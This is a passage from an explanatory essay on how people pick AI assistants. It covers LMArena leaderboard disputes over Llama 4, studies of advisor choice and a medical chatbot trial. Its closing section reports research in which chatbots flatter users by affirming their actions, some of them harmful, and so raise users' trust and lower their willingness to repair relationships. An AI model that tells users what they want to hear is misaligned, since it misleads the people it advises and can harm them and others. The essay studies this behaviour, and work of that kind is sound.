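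Testers soon noticed that Maverick did worse outside LMArena. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons. In these, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth under Style Control, LMArena's adjustment for length and formatting. Within a week of the launch, LMArena had also ranked the downloadable version, which placed 32nd.

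LMArena put most of the blame on Meta. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. LMArena also said it was changing its policies to prevent a repeat. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained the models on test questions. But Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

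The 32nd place probably makes the released model look worse than it was. The Decoder notes that the scores of neighbouring models often differed only slightly, and that some older models ranked above widely used ones from Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*, which combines results from many benchmarks, puts it 15th of 101 models at the time of its release. Someone choosing a model could therefore have found Maverick in second, fifth, 15th or 32nd place, depending on the version and the ranking method.

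Even without any trickery, a leaderboard ranking may not apply to the assistant a person uses. A free assistant may run a smaller model than the one at the top of the leaderboard, or the same model with different instructions. To use a ranking properly, people would have to know which model their assistant runs, and most have no reason to find out.

### The audit and the reply

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published an audit of the leaderboard, *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They used records of about two million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose that they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer comparisons than its rivals.

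Singh and colleagues found that LMArena let companies privately test unreleased models under false names and publish a score only for the one they eventually released. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

Testing many variants of a model and keeping the highest-scoring one raises the score even if all the variants are equally good, because every rating is partly luck and the highest is likely to have had good luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

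LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the scores of the identical copies of the model were within each other's margin of error. That is correct, since the scores differed by 17 points and each had a margin of about 20 points either way. But it doesn't really answer the criticism, because people who look at a leaderboard see ranks, and luck alone moved the model past four others.

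The two sides disagree more seriously about how much a company can gain by testing many variants. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper gives inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, argues that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each.

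LMArena's figure is plausible for variants of equal quality. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, and the luckiest of 50 equal variants would be rated about 14 points too high on average, a little over two standard errors. A model that was really 14 points better would win about two more votes in a hundred. LMArena also says that the advantage disappears as new votes come in after the release, which is true of the part that comes from luck. By then, the company may already have put the higher score in its announcement.

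Real variants usually differ, as the two versions of Cohere's larger model did, so a company can gain more by choosing among them. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That defence depends on votes measuring the quality of advice, because if voters also reward emoticons and length, developers will partly select for those. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response did not address this problem, and argued that hiding the rejected variants' scores encourages companies to game the ranking.

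Some of the other disputes are less serious than they look. LMArena and the audit by Singh and colleagues give similar figures for open models' share of the data. The audit gives 8.9% for *fully* open-source models and another 29.7% for those whose trained weights anyone can download, a total of 38.6%. LMArena puts the share at 40.9%, but complains that the audit reports only 8.8%. Both sides also agree that the largest companies' models appear more often. Google's and OpenAI's models each received about a fifth of the data, and LMArena says it deliberately shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

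Data from the leaderboard can help a company train models that do well on it. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena rightly objects that an AI judge, not human voters, scores ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't measure how many points the training would add on the real leaderboard. But it suggests that a model can learn what this kind of test rewards without improving much at other tasks.

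Singh and colleagues also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. This can make ratings less reliable, because the Bradley-Terry method compares old and new models through their shared opponents.

LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. If a company had tested more than 10 models at once, LMArena also promised to label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. It did not accept the audit's main recommendation, to publish the score of every variant. That would have been the most useful change for people choosing a model, because they could have seen whether a company's top score was typical of its models or the best of 27 attempts.

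### Two votes out of tens of thousands

Even with no private testing, the top place can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues searched a set of past Chatbot Arena results for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. They estimated how much each vote influenced the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ratings. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, put a different model first.

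This is a worst case, since the researchers chose which votes to remove, and losing two votes at random would almost never matter. Under the Bradley-Terry method, some votes can affect ratings much more than others. If a leading model beats a much weaker one, its rating barely changes because the win was expected, but a loss to the same opponent lowers its rating much more. Two surprising results can therefore decide the order of two models with almost equal ratings.

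The finding shows that the top models were practically tied, which is a problem mainly for people who care which one is first. Huang and colleagues found that rankings are more sensitive to removing votes when scores are closer together, so removing a few would not promote a model 100 points behind. They also found that MT-bench, which uses expert judges and carefully written questions, was much more stable than Chatbot Arena.

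The leader also changes quickly. Singh and colleagues report that a Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model on 20 November, and another Google model the next day. Someone who always used the top-ranked model would have switched twice in a week, probably for no noticeable benefit. It would make more sense to treat the top ten or so as a group and choose among them on other grounds.

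### Who looks at rankings

The only close look at leaderboard users in these sources comes from eight interviews with computer scientists at the University of Waterloo in Canada.

 

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, asked six graduate students and two postdoctoral researchers how they choose models for their work. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues and other people they trusted, and one said 90% of their use came from recommendations. Participants trusted companies' claims about their own models least.

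Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted rankings but used them as a rough guide. One participant described a ranking as "like a prior to somehow limit my search space", which is a sensible way to use one. But five of the eight had barely heard of rankings, so it is hard to see how all of them could have been using them. By the paper's own count, only three participants described leaderboards as a way to narrow the options. The interviewer also showed everyone examples of leaderboards, so some participants may have been giving first impressions. Their unanimous preference for leaderboards based on votes over those based on fixed tests may also partly reflect first impressions.

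Eight interviews can show that a way of choosing exists, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample of computer scientists, five out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about a quarter to nine-tenths. This sample was not random, because the researchers recruited through one department and participants' contacts, and the interviewer already knew some of the participants. Still, if people who work with computers for a living can be unaware of leaderboards, most people asking about a rash or their rent probably don't consult them.

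Rankings could influence people who never look at them. A colleague who recommends a model may have seen it at the top of a leaderboard, or read an article by someone who had. Meta advertised a high score for Llama, evidently believing customers would care about it, but this doesn't show how many of them chose Llama because of its rank.

Sadeghi and colleagues leave the effect of leaderboards on actual choices to future research. The instability of the top place could help with such a study. When two models are practically tied, luck largely decides which ranks first, so if the first-place model consistently gained more new users over the following weeks, its rank would be a likely cause.

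### From test scores to advice

Fixed benchmarks avoid some of the problems with votes because each question has a known answer. But companies can train models on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and small decisions about marking can change a model's score even when its ability hasn't changed. The Decoder reports that the score of Llama 4 Scout, a smaller model in the same family as Maverick, rose from 36 to 43 when the testing firm Artificial Analysis began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A".

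*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested whether a model that does well on a test gives people good advice, in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

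The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using chatbots, which works out to a little under half of the control group's responses. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. People with chatbots chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 56% for the models alone and 20% for random guessing.

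| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions in a participant's final answer (average, 95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Much of the gap came from the conversations between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary information, and the participant added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Doctors learn to ask for missing details, but the models' replies often didn't include such questions. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one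 received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Even when a model named a relevant condition, participants left it out of their final answer about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were relevant, hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. We would expect this result from people who can't judge medical advice, so a longer list of possibilities may not help them even if it includes the right one.

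Llama 3 was best at naming relevant conditions alone, Command R+ was best in conversation, and GPT-4o's users did best in their final answers. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. But someone who chose Llama 3 because it named a relevant condition 99% of the time would have had no better result than someone who chose GPT-4o, and Llama 3 was the worst of the three at deciding what the patient should do.

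Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted the results. They gave the models 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while its users' accuracy was below 20%. They also replaced the participants with AI models playing patients. These simulated patients named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on a scenario did not predict how people would do on it.

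The trial is strong evidence that exam scores overstate how much a chatbot will help its user. It is weaker evidence that the scores are useless for choosing a chatbot, because a test that overstated every model's performance equally would still rank them correctly. The trial tested only three models, so it can't show whether people would get better help from one with a much higher score. The participants were also paid £2.25 to imagine their symptoms. Someone with a real headache might describe it more fully and read the answer more carefully, or might be too frightened to do either.

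All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether newer models' higher benchmark scores will mean better results for users. More medical knowledge can't help much with naming conditions, since the old models already succeeded in 95% of cases when they had all the facts. Newer models would have to get more information from their users and make the most important advice harder to overlook. Better judgement could also help with deciding what the patient should do, which the models alone got right only 56% of the time.

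There is some evidence that models still struggle to get the information they need. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), AI models and resident physicians questioned the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases, with up to 20 exchanges for each. The physicians reached the right diagnosis in 48% of cases and the models in 27%, and the physicians needed 40% fewer exchanges. One model usually stopped after about five exchanges and was right 25% of the time. Simulated patients were a poor guide to real ones in the Oxford trial, so we can't infer from these figures how newer models would do with the public. But the results fit the argument in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) that medical tests usually begin with a well-described case, even though arriving at that description is a large part of a doctor's work.

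## Laboratory experiments on choosing between advisors

Laboratory experiments can show how people choose between advisors. The researchers program the advisors, so they know which one is better, and then they see which one participants pick. The medical trial by Bean and colleagues can't show how people choose, because the researchers assigned each person a model.

*Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024) added a choice of advisor to the judge-advisor design, in which people answer each question before and after seeing advice. Each participant first worked with two advisors in turn, for between 10 and 60 questions each. In a second phase, the participant gave a first answer to each question and then picked one of the two advisors before seeing any advice. Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine of these experiments online and analysed the choices of 360 people.

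The advisors were simple computer programs, not chatbots. In three experiments, two boxes of dots flashed for 0.3 seconds, and participants judged which box held more dots. The software adjusted the difficulty so that they were right about 71% of the time before seeing advice. In the other six experiments, participants answered questions about the dates of historical events, such as whether Roger Bannister ran the first four-minute mile before or after a given year. They got 59% of these before-or-after questions right without help. In three of the dates experiments, participants learned after each question whether their final answer was right. In the other three, and in all the dots experiments, they never found out.

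### How agreement can stand in for accuracy

Without feedback, a participant can see only whether an advisor agrees with him. This is still informative. If two people answer independently and both are usually right, they will agree more often than not, because there is only one right answer.

Suppose a participant is right with probability *p* and an advisor with probability *a*, and each question has two possible answers. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

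agreement = *a* × *p* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *p*)

A participant who is right 71% of the time agrees with an 80%-accurate advisor on 62.6% of the questions (0.8 × 0.71 + 0.2 × 0.29) and with a 60%-accurate advisor on 54.2%. The better advisor agrees with the participant more often, but the gap in agreement is only about 8 points, compared with 20 points in accuracy.

How much it shrinks depends on how much the participant knows:

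| Participant is right | Agrees with the 80%-accurate advisor | Agrees with the 60%-accurate advisor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 74% | 58% | 16 points |
| 71% | 62.6% | 54.2% | 8.4 points |
| 59% | 55.4% | 51.8% | 3.6 points |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 50% | None |
| 40% | 44% | 48% | −4 points |

People who are guessing can't tell which advisor is better from how often each one agrees with them. If someone is wrong more often than right, perhaps because of a common misconception, the worse advisor will agree with her more. So agreement is a decent guide for people who already know the subject fairly well, but they need advice least.

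The calculation also assumes that the advisor answers independently of the person being advised. Jaquiery and Yeung point out that agreement stops being evidence of accuracy if the advisor and the person share the same biases, or if the advisor tailors its answer to what the person already thinks, as a flattering chatbot does.

### What people chose, with and without feedback

Each experiment offered one of three pairs of advisors. The table gives the average share of choices that went to the advisor named first.

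| Choice of advisor | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate over less accurate | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| More agreeing over less agreeing | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Accurate over agreeing | 54% | 49% | 83% |

Chance could easily explain the departures from 50% in four of the nine cells (45%, 52%, 54% and 49%). The other five probably reflect real preferences.

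People can apparently tell a more accurate advisor from a less accurate one without learning the right answers, at least in the dots task, where participants picked the more accurate advisor 57% of the time. They had seen 60 answers from each advisor. With that many answers, about four in five participants would agree more often with the more accurate advisor than with the other. In the dates task, participants knew less and saw only 15 answers from each advisor, so only about half would agree more often with the more accurate advisor, and a third would agree more often with the other. It is therefore unsurprising that they showed no preference for the more accurate one.

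Participants who got feedback on the same 15 questions picked the more accurate advisor much more often, 67% of the time. But about six in seven of them would have seen that advisor get more answers right than the other, which suggests that many didn't fully use what they had seen.

When the advisors differed mainly in how often they agreed, people without feedback preferred the more agreeing one. In the dots task this didn't give them worse advice, because both advisors were right 71% of the time. In the dates task the less agreeing advisor was slightly more accurate (71% against 67%), so the preference was a small mistake. The preference seemed to disappear with feedback, although the difference between 63% without feedback and 52% with it could be luck.

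The last pair contrasted an accurate advisor with one that tended to agree with the participant. In the dots task, the accurate advisor was right 80% of the time. The agreeing advisor agreed with the participant 80% of the time whether the participant was right or wrong, so its agreement carried no information. It was right on only 62.6% of questions, less often than participants were on their own. Participants' accuracy rose by about five percentage points with the accurate advisor and fell by about one point with the agreeing one. Yet without feedback, participants chose the accurate advisor only about half the time.

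People varied widely around that average. Some always picked the accurate advisor, some always picked the agreeing one, and others were spread fairly evenly in between. Jaquiery and Yeung suggest that strong preferences for accuracy and for agreement may have cancelled out. They also note that people who can't tell two advisors apart may settle on one arbitrarily. Each person took part in only one experiment, so the experiments could not test whether a preference for agreement is a lasting trait.

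With feedback, participants picked the accurate advisor 83% of the time, the strongest preference in the series. This is good evidence that feedback matters, but the figure comes from 31 people and an unusually easy comparison. In this version, participants marked a date on a timeline. The accurate advisor missed the true year by 4 years on average, and the agreeing advisor missed it by 16, about as much as the participants did. Ten or fifteen answers are more than enough to notice a difference that large. The 83% figure is therefore no guide to how often people would find the better of two leading chatbots after a few graded answers.

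### When advice confirms what everybody expects

Economists have a related theory about why experts might tell clients what they want to hear. If clients take agreement with common opinion as a sign of competence, an expert who wants repeat business should confirm it, whatever she thinks. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, tested whether clients judge competence this way.

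In a laboratory in Toulouse, 307 people guessed the colour of a ball that a computer drew from a jar. The jar held ten balls, either six green and four blue or seven green and three blue, and participants knew the mix. A cartoon robot advised them. Each robot was equally likely to be perfect (always right) or defective (right half the time). The first piece of advice in each round was free. The participant then decided whether to pay the same robot for advice about a second draw. A right guess earned 500 points (€5), and the second piece of advice cost 5 points. The participant learned whether the robot was perfect only after the second guess.

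How should the first piece of advice change someone's opinion of the robot? With six green balls, a perfect robot says "green" 60% of the time, because that is how often the ball is green. A defective robot says "green" 50% of the time. Since the two kinds are equally common, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

P(perfect, after "green") = 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) ≈ 0.55

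P(perfect, after "blue") = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.44

With seven green balls, the same calculation gives 0.58 and 0.38. A robot deserves slightly more trust if its answer matches expectations and slightly less if it contradicts them.

With six green balls, the robot's earlier answer shouldn't affect whether anyone buys more advice. Even after it has said "blue", its next answer will be right with probability 0.44 + 0.56/2, or 72%, while always guessing green is right only 60% of the time. With seven green balls, the earlier answer should matter, because always guessing green is right 70% of the time. After "green", the robot's next answer will be right 79% of the time, so the advice is worth about 46 points and costs 5. After "blue", it will be right only 69% of the time, so a sensible buyer wouldn't buy more advice.

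Participants bought advice about equally often regardless of what the robot had said first. In the main sessions with one robot, they bought advice 55% of the time with six green balls and 49% with seven. Both rates are low for advice that was usually worth at least nine times its price. Between 22% and 34% of people, depending on the session, either bought all the advice on offer or bought none.

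Right after the robot's first answer, Bregolin and colleagues asked 99 of the participants how likely it was that the robot was perfect. About half gave the same rating on average whether it had said "green" or "blue". Around a quarter changed their rating in the right direction, and about one in eight in the wrong direction. With seven green balls, the average rating was 4.8 points higher after "green" than after "blue", whereas the difference under Bayes' rule would be 21 points. People who rated their robot higher were no more likely to buy its advice. The researchers didn't pay for accurate ratings, so some participants may not have thought hard about them, but participants showed the same indifference in their purchases, which involved money.

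The neglect is easier to see in the sessions that offered two robots. The robots were programmed to give the same answer if both were perfect or both were defective, so a disagreement meant that one was perfect and the other defective. With seven green balls, the robot that said "green" had a 70% chance of being perfect. The best plan was to buy advice from that robot alone, but most participants bought from both or from neither.

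People used the advice sensibly when guessing the ball's colour. They usually guessed the colour the robot recommended, and followed it more readily when it said "green", as they should. But they hardly used its answers as evidence about the robot itself.

Participants may have had little reason to work out the probabilities, because the stakes were low. With seven green balls, someone who bought advice after "blue" and followed it lost about 11 points on average compared with someone who didn't. That was worth 11 cents, and only if the computer happened to pick that round for payment. Participants lost more by not buying good advice, about 41 points each time a robot had said "green".

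### Why agreement mattered in one experiment and not in the other

The two sets of results seem to conflict. Jaquiery and Yeung's participants preferred advisors that had agreed with them, but those in Toulouse didn't care whether a robot had confirmed their expectations.

The amount of evidence probably explains much of the difference. Suppose someone in the dots task knows that one advisor is 80% accurate and the other 60%, but not which is which. One agreement moves the odds that an advisor is the better one from even to about 1.15 to one (62.6 divided by 54.2). One "green" from a robot moves the odds that it is perfect to 1.2 to one. A single answer is about equally weak evidence in both experiments, but the participants in Toulouse had seen only one when they had to decide, while those in the dots task had seen 60 from each advisor. After 60 typical answers from each, the odds reach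 nearly six to one.

The kind of agreement also differed. In the dots task, people formed an opinion and then saw the advisor agree or disagree, which was easy to notice. The participants in Toulouse could judge the ball's color only from the mix in the jar. To learn anything about the robot, they had to work out that a perfect one says "green" more often than a defective one, which is much less obvious. Nobody has yet varied the two factors separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

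Ordinary chatbot use is closer to the dots task, because users often have an opinion before they ask and see many answers from the same assistant. The Toulouse results are more relevant to people who ask an unfamiliar assistant one question on a subject they have no view about. They will probably use the answer without forming much of an opinion of the assistant.

### What people learn from feedback

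Feedback helped Jaquiery and Yeung's participants because only being right counted. Often it also matters how serious a mistake is. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 people that separate how often advice is right from how much it earns. Participants repeatedly chose between lotteries without knowing the odds, with advice from two sources that sometimes disagreed. Some of the advice came from people who had already played, and they tended to recommend the option that paid more *most of the time*, even if it paid less on average. The rest came from algorithms, some of which recommended the option with the higher average payoff and others the option that usually paid more.

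Participants learned to prefer whichever advisor favoured the option that usually did better, whether that was the human or the algorithm, and this often overturned their initial preference. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which advisor was right more often.

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose flood insurance costs $500 a year, and an uninsured household has a one-in-50 chance each year of a flood that would cost it $40,000. One advisor recommends buying the insurance and another recommends going without. Going without turns out better in 49 years out of 50, but it costs $800 a year on average (a fiftieth of $40,000), $300 more than the premium. After ten years, 82% of households will have had no flood and will have seen the worse advisor's recommendation turn out better every year.

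Financial, legal and medical advice often follows this pattern of small savings in most cases and disaster in a few. A user with perfect feedback could still choose the wrong advisor, and a leaderboard that counts right answers without weighting errors by the harm they cause could rank the wrong advisor first.

People also find it hard to judge whether advice is worth its price. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) asked 311 students in Osaka to forecast share prices 30 days ahead and to bid for forecasts from another source. Each student could buy from only one source, which was a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of 198 professional analysts, or the average forecast of 233 other students. They bid an average of 4.97 points out of 10 for the algorithm's forecasts, 4.21 for the analysts' and 3.02 for the students'.

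The algorithm's forecasts were the worst of the three. To avoid losing money on average, participants should have bid nothing for them, and no more than 1.94 for the analysts' or 1.11 for the students'. After a first round of results, their bids followed much the same order as before. Hanaki and colleagues then ran a second experiment with more frequent and more detailed feedback, including how much each participant had gained or lost by buying advice. Participants still overpaid, especially for the algorithm's forecasts. They raised their bids when the advice had made their own forecasts more accurate, without properly accounting for what they had paid for it.

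Skill at forecasting share prices is hard to judge because luck largely determines whether any single forecast turns out well. Ten results are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, whereas ten historical dates were enough to identify an advisor that was usually off by 16 years. Feedback helps only if there is enough of it to distinguish differences in quality from luck, and if it measures what the user cares about.

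### Agreeing with the reasons or with the decision

In the experiment by Park and colleagues, people chose between three chatbots. The one that argued from their own values for the opposite of the decision those values favoured got 40% of the choices. The one that matched both their values and that decision got 31%, and the one that matched only the decision got 29%. Each would have got a third if people had chosen at random, so they had a modest preference for the first.

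Park and colleagues consider an encouraging explanation, that people want a fresh view from someone who cares about the same things. If so, people seek agreement less than the dots experiments suggest. But the researchers inferred what participants would decide from the values questionnaire instead of asking them. A person who puts family above career may still want to take the promotion, in which case the chatbot's "opposite" recommendation would match her own preference.

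The details of the dilemmas make this more plausible. The participants leaned towards caring for others over personal success, and they preferred the 40% chatbot more strongly in the dilemmas that set those values against each other. In those dilemmas, it would typically recommend the self-interested option for an unselfish reason, such as taking the promotion because the extra money will help the children. People might well like such advice for reasons unrelated to wanting a challenge.

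The preference was also weaker when participants chose an advisor for new tasks without seeing its replies first. The chatbot that matched both participants' values and their decisions gained about 13 points relative to the one that matched only their values, and no chatbot had a clear lead. Participants with the most clear-cut values declined to consult any of the three chatbots 17% of the time, compared with 5% for those whose values were more evenly balanced. All the choices were hypothetical.

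### Human or machine

Until recently, researchers who studied how people choose advisors mostly asked whether people prefer a human or a machine. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on forecasting. In the first, 361 people used application files to predict how well business students had done. Some participants first saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, with the true results. Others saw the results of their own forecasts, the results of both their own and the model's, or no results. All participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

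In all five experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model forecast better than the humans did, yet people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat the human. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, and attribute it to people losing confidence in a machine faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seem to report the reverse. They measured the weight people give to advice:

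weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed how much a man weighed from a photograph. They all then received the same advice, "163 pounds", which was one pound off the truth, and gave a final guess. The weight a person gave the advice is how far they moved from their first guess toward it, as a fraction of the distance between the two. Someone who moved from 150 pounds to 156, for example, gave it a weight of 6/13, or 0.46. The weight was 0.45 among people who thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who thought it came from other people.

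The two findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had not seen the model's forecasts chose it more often than they chose the human. People seem to trust algorithms at first and then lose trust in them after seeing them make mistakes. Logg and colleagues also found that professional forecasters gave an algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. This is worrying for institutions that let their own experts choose an AI system.

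The finding that feedback leads people to the better advisor is compatible with algorithm aversion. Jaquiery and Yeung's two advisors were both computer programs, so participants had no reason to judge them by different standards. Choosing between two chatbots is closer to this than to choosing between a chatbot and a doctor. Feedback should therefore help people choose between AI models, even if it puts some people off AI altogether.

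Two large reviews suggest that the general preference for humans is small and depends on the task. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average effect of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average response to AI falls at about the 42nd percentile of responses to the alternative. They describe the resistance as rapidly evolving and often an artefact of how researchers study it. According to MIT Sloan's (2025) summary, the second review, which covers more than 160 studies, found that people prefer AI when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment.

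More recent evidence suggests that people now find chatbots' personal advice impressive too. In the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, ChatGPT's average trustworthiness rating was higher than roughly four-fifths of the ratings given to human advisors. The human advisors were other participants, not experts, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with ChatGPT's 525. More than a third of the people they advised doubted that they were talking to a human, but the ratings differed just as clearly among those who believed it. Participants did not choose their advisor, so the ratings don't show whom they would have asked.

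### From dots and dates to real advice

Researchers use artificial tasks, such as judgments about dots, because each question takes seconds and has a known answer. They can therefore collect dozens of choices from each person and compare them with the best possible choice. They can also give feedback to some people and withhold it from others, which separates the effect of feedback from differences between the people. Surveys of chatbot users don't allow this comparison or this control over feedback.

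The direction of the results probably carries over to real advice better than the percentages do. Feedback should help people find the better of two AI models when they can get it, as programmers can by running the code. Questions about tax and symptoms are more like the experiments without feedback, in which people did little better than chance at choosing the accurate advisor over the one who agreed with them. Participants also had to choose between two advisors each time, whereas most people have the easier option of keeping the assistant they already use.

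The little evidence here suggests that people choose advisors less well when more is at stake, so their choices may be no better in life than in the laboratory. In *When it really matters* (2026), a laboratory experiment, participants were less willing to use an algorithm that was recognisably better than a human expert when the decision was particularly important. The experiment tested the choice between human and machine, and nobody knows whether high stakes also distort the choice between two machines.

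The advisors in these experiments also differed much more in accuracy than the leading assistants are likely to. If one advisor is right 71% of the time and another 64%, the translator needs about 700 graded answers from each to tell which is better. She needs far more if she can't grade the answers and can only compare how often each advisor agrees with her. Even if she is right 71% of the time herself, the better advisor will agree with her on only 3 more questions in every hundred, and she would need about 4,400 answers from each to detect that difference. If she is right 59% of the time, like the participants who dated historical events, she would need about 25,000 from each.

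## Assistants that agree with their users

People who can't check an advisor's answers often prefer an advisor that agrees with them, as participants did in the dots and dates experiments. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how people respond when they do.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

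Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models three sets of messages. The first contained 3,027 requests for personal advice. The second contained 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong, and in every case the forum had decided that they were. The third contained 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Another AI model judged whether each reply affirmed what the user had done or planned to do.

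The paper's main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, which seems to mean 49 percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87%, a difference of 48 points. On the Reddit posts, the models affirmed the user in 51% of cases and the forum in none, so a relative increase can't be calculated. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful actions, for which the paper gives no human figure.

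Humans score zero on the Reddit posts by design, because the researchers picked posts where the forum had blamed the poster. The forum can be wrong, and a model that disagreed with it for good reasons would still count as sycophantic. Cheng and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that the result holds when paid raters judge the posts instead. The 87% figure also excludes replies that took no clear position, and the median model took a clear position on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

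The affirmation was often hard to spot. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* describes a user who asked if they were wrong to pretend to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. A model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

Newer models still side with their users. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. With its default settings, the model told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 25% of the conflicts, which is hard to justify unless nobody was at fault.

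### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first, 804 participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. Reddit users had blamed the poster in each case, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read a reply that either affirmed the poster's actions or agreed with the Reddit users, in either a warm, human-like tone or a neutral, machine-like one. In the second experiment, 801 participants read the neutral versions, and the researchers told some that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had.

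In the third experiment, 800 participants each spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other was critical. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies changed the average rating, on scales from 1 to 7. All the differences are statistically significant.

| Rating | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
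|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the advisor's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the advisor's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

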